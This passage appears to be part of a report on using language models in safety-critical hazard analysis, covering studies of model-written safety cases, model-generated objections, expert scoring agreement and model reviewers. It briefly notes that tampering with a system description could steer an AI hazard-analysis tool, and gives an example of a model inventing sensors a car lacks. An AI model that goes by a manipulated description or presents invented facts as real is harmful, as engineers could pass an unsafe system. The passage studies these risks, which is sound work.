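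The test mainly measured how closely the models' safety cases matched ones that people had already written. If the people had missed a hazard, a model could score highly by missing it too. The results therefore show that models can fill in a template, but not that they can tell when it is wrong for the system.

A model can also invent facts to fill a blank. In Viger's example, an engineer asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model answers yes, citing infrared sensors that the car doesn't have.

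Alexander (2026) argues in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* that hazard analysis is valuable because engineers learn about the system while doing it, and that nobody can tell from the finished document how much they learned. If a model writes the hazard list and an engineer only approves it, the company may get a better list without anyone there understanding the hazards.

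### Language models that raise objections

Viger and colleagues used a language model to generate objections to safety cases. They assessed 171 objections and asked eight practitioners to try the method. The practitioners added about 32% of the model's objections to their safety cases. Only about 5% of the objections were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. In the practitioners' trial, about 30% of the objections came only from the model and about 23% only from people, so either alone would have missed many.

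Mistakes are also less dangerous here. If a model invents an objection, an engineer wastes time on it, whereas an invented sensor could make a dangerous car look safe. At ten minutes each, though, 171 objections would take more than 28 hours to review.

It is also hard to agree on which objections are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed scores that two experts had given to these objections. One score was for how well the objection explained why the problem mattered. For a car's cruise control, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 objections, or 56%. They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, because both gave most objections the top score. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore slightly below zero:

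(0.56 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

The highest kappa for any of the scores was 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the scoring instead, using objections on which the experts had agreed. The software can score more consistently, but it was trained to imitate the experts and cannot establish whether an objection describes a real hazard. They also cite a warning from Patrick Graydon's work that a general search for objections may not replace safety analysis.

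Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested four models as reviewers of whole safety cases. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too general to be useful. Developers have since released much stronger models, which would probably do better.

A stronger model can still be misled about the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that carry out hazard analysis. One hazard it identifies is that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. An outdated description could have the same effect by accident. If the company forgot to mention that its agent has internet access, even an excellent model might not object to that access.

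### Cheaper copying and cheaper checking

Language models probably help more with copying safety arguments than with checking them, at least when nobody visits the site. A model can adapt an old safety case to a new site in minutes, with the right names and addresses and no details left over from the old site. The adapted text would also look new to software that compares documents, so the easiest of the six steps would become less useful. Models make checking less work only where the reviewer can work from the documents. They can quickly list assumptions and raise objections, but somebody still has to watch the system in use and talk to the staff.

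An organisation can choose which of these uses to encourage. It could let authors adapt the text with a model, but require them to first submit a hazard search that people carried out at the site. The practitioners in Viger's trial found the model especially useful for checking their own first attempt. Searching first also keeps the model's list from limiting what people look for.
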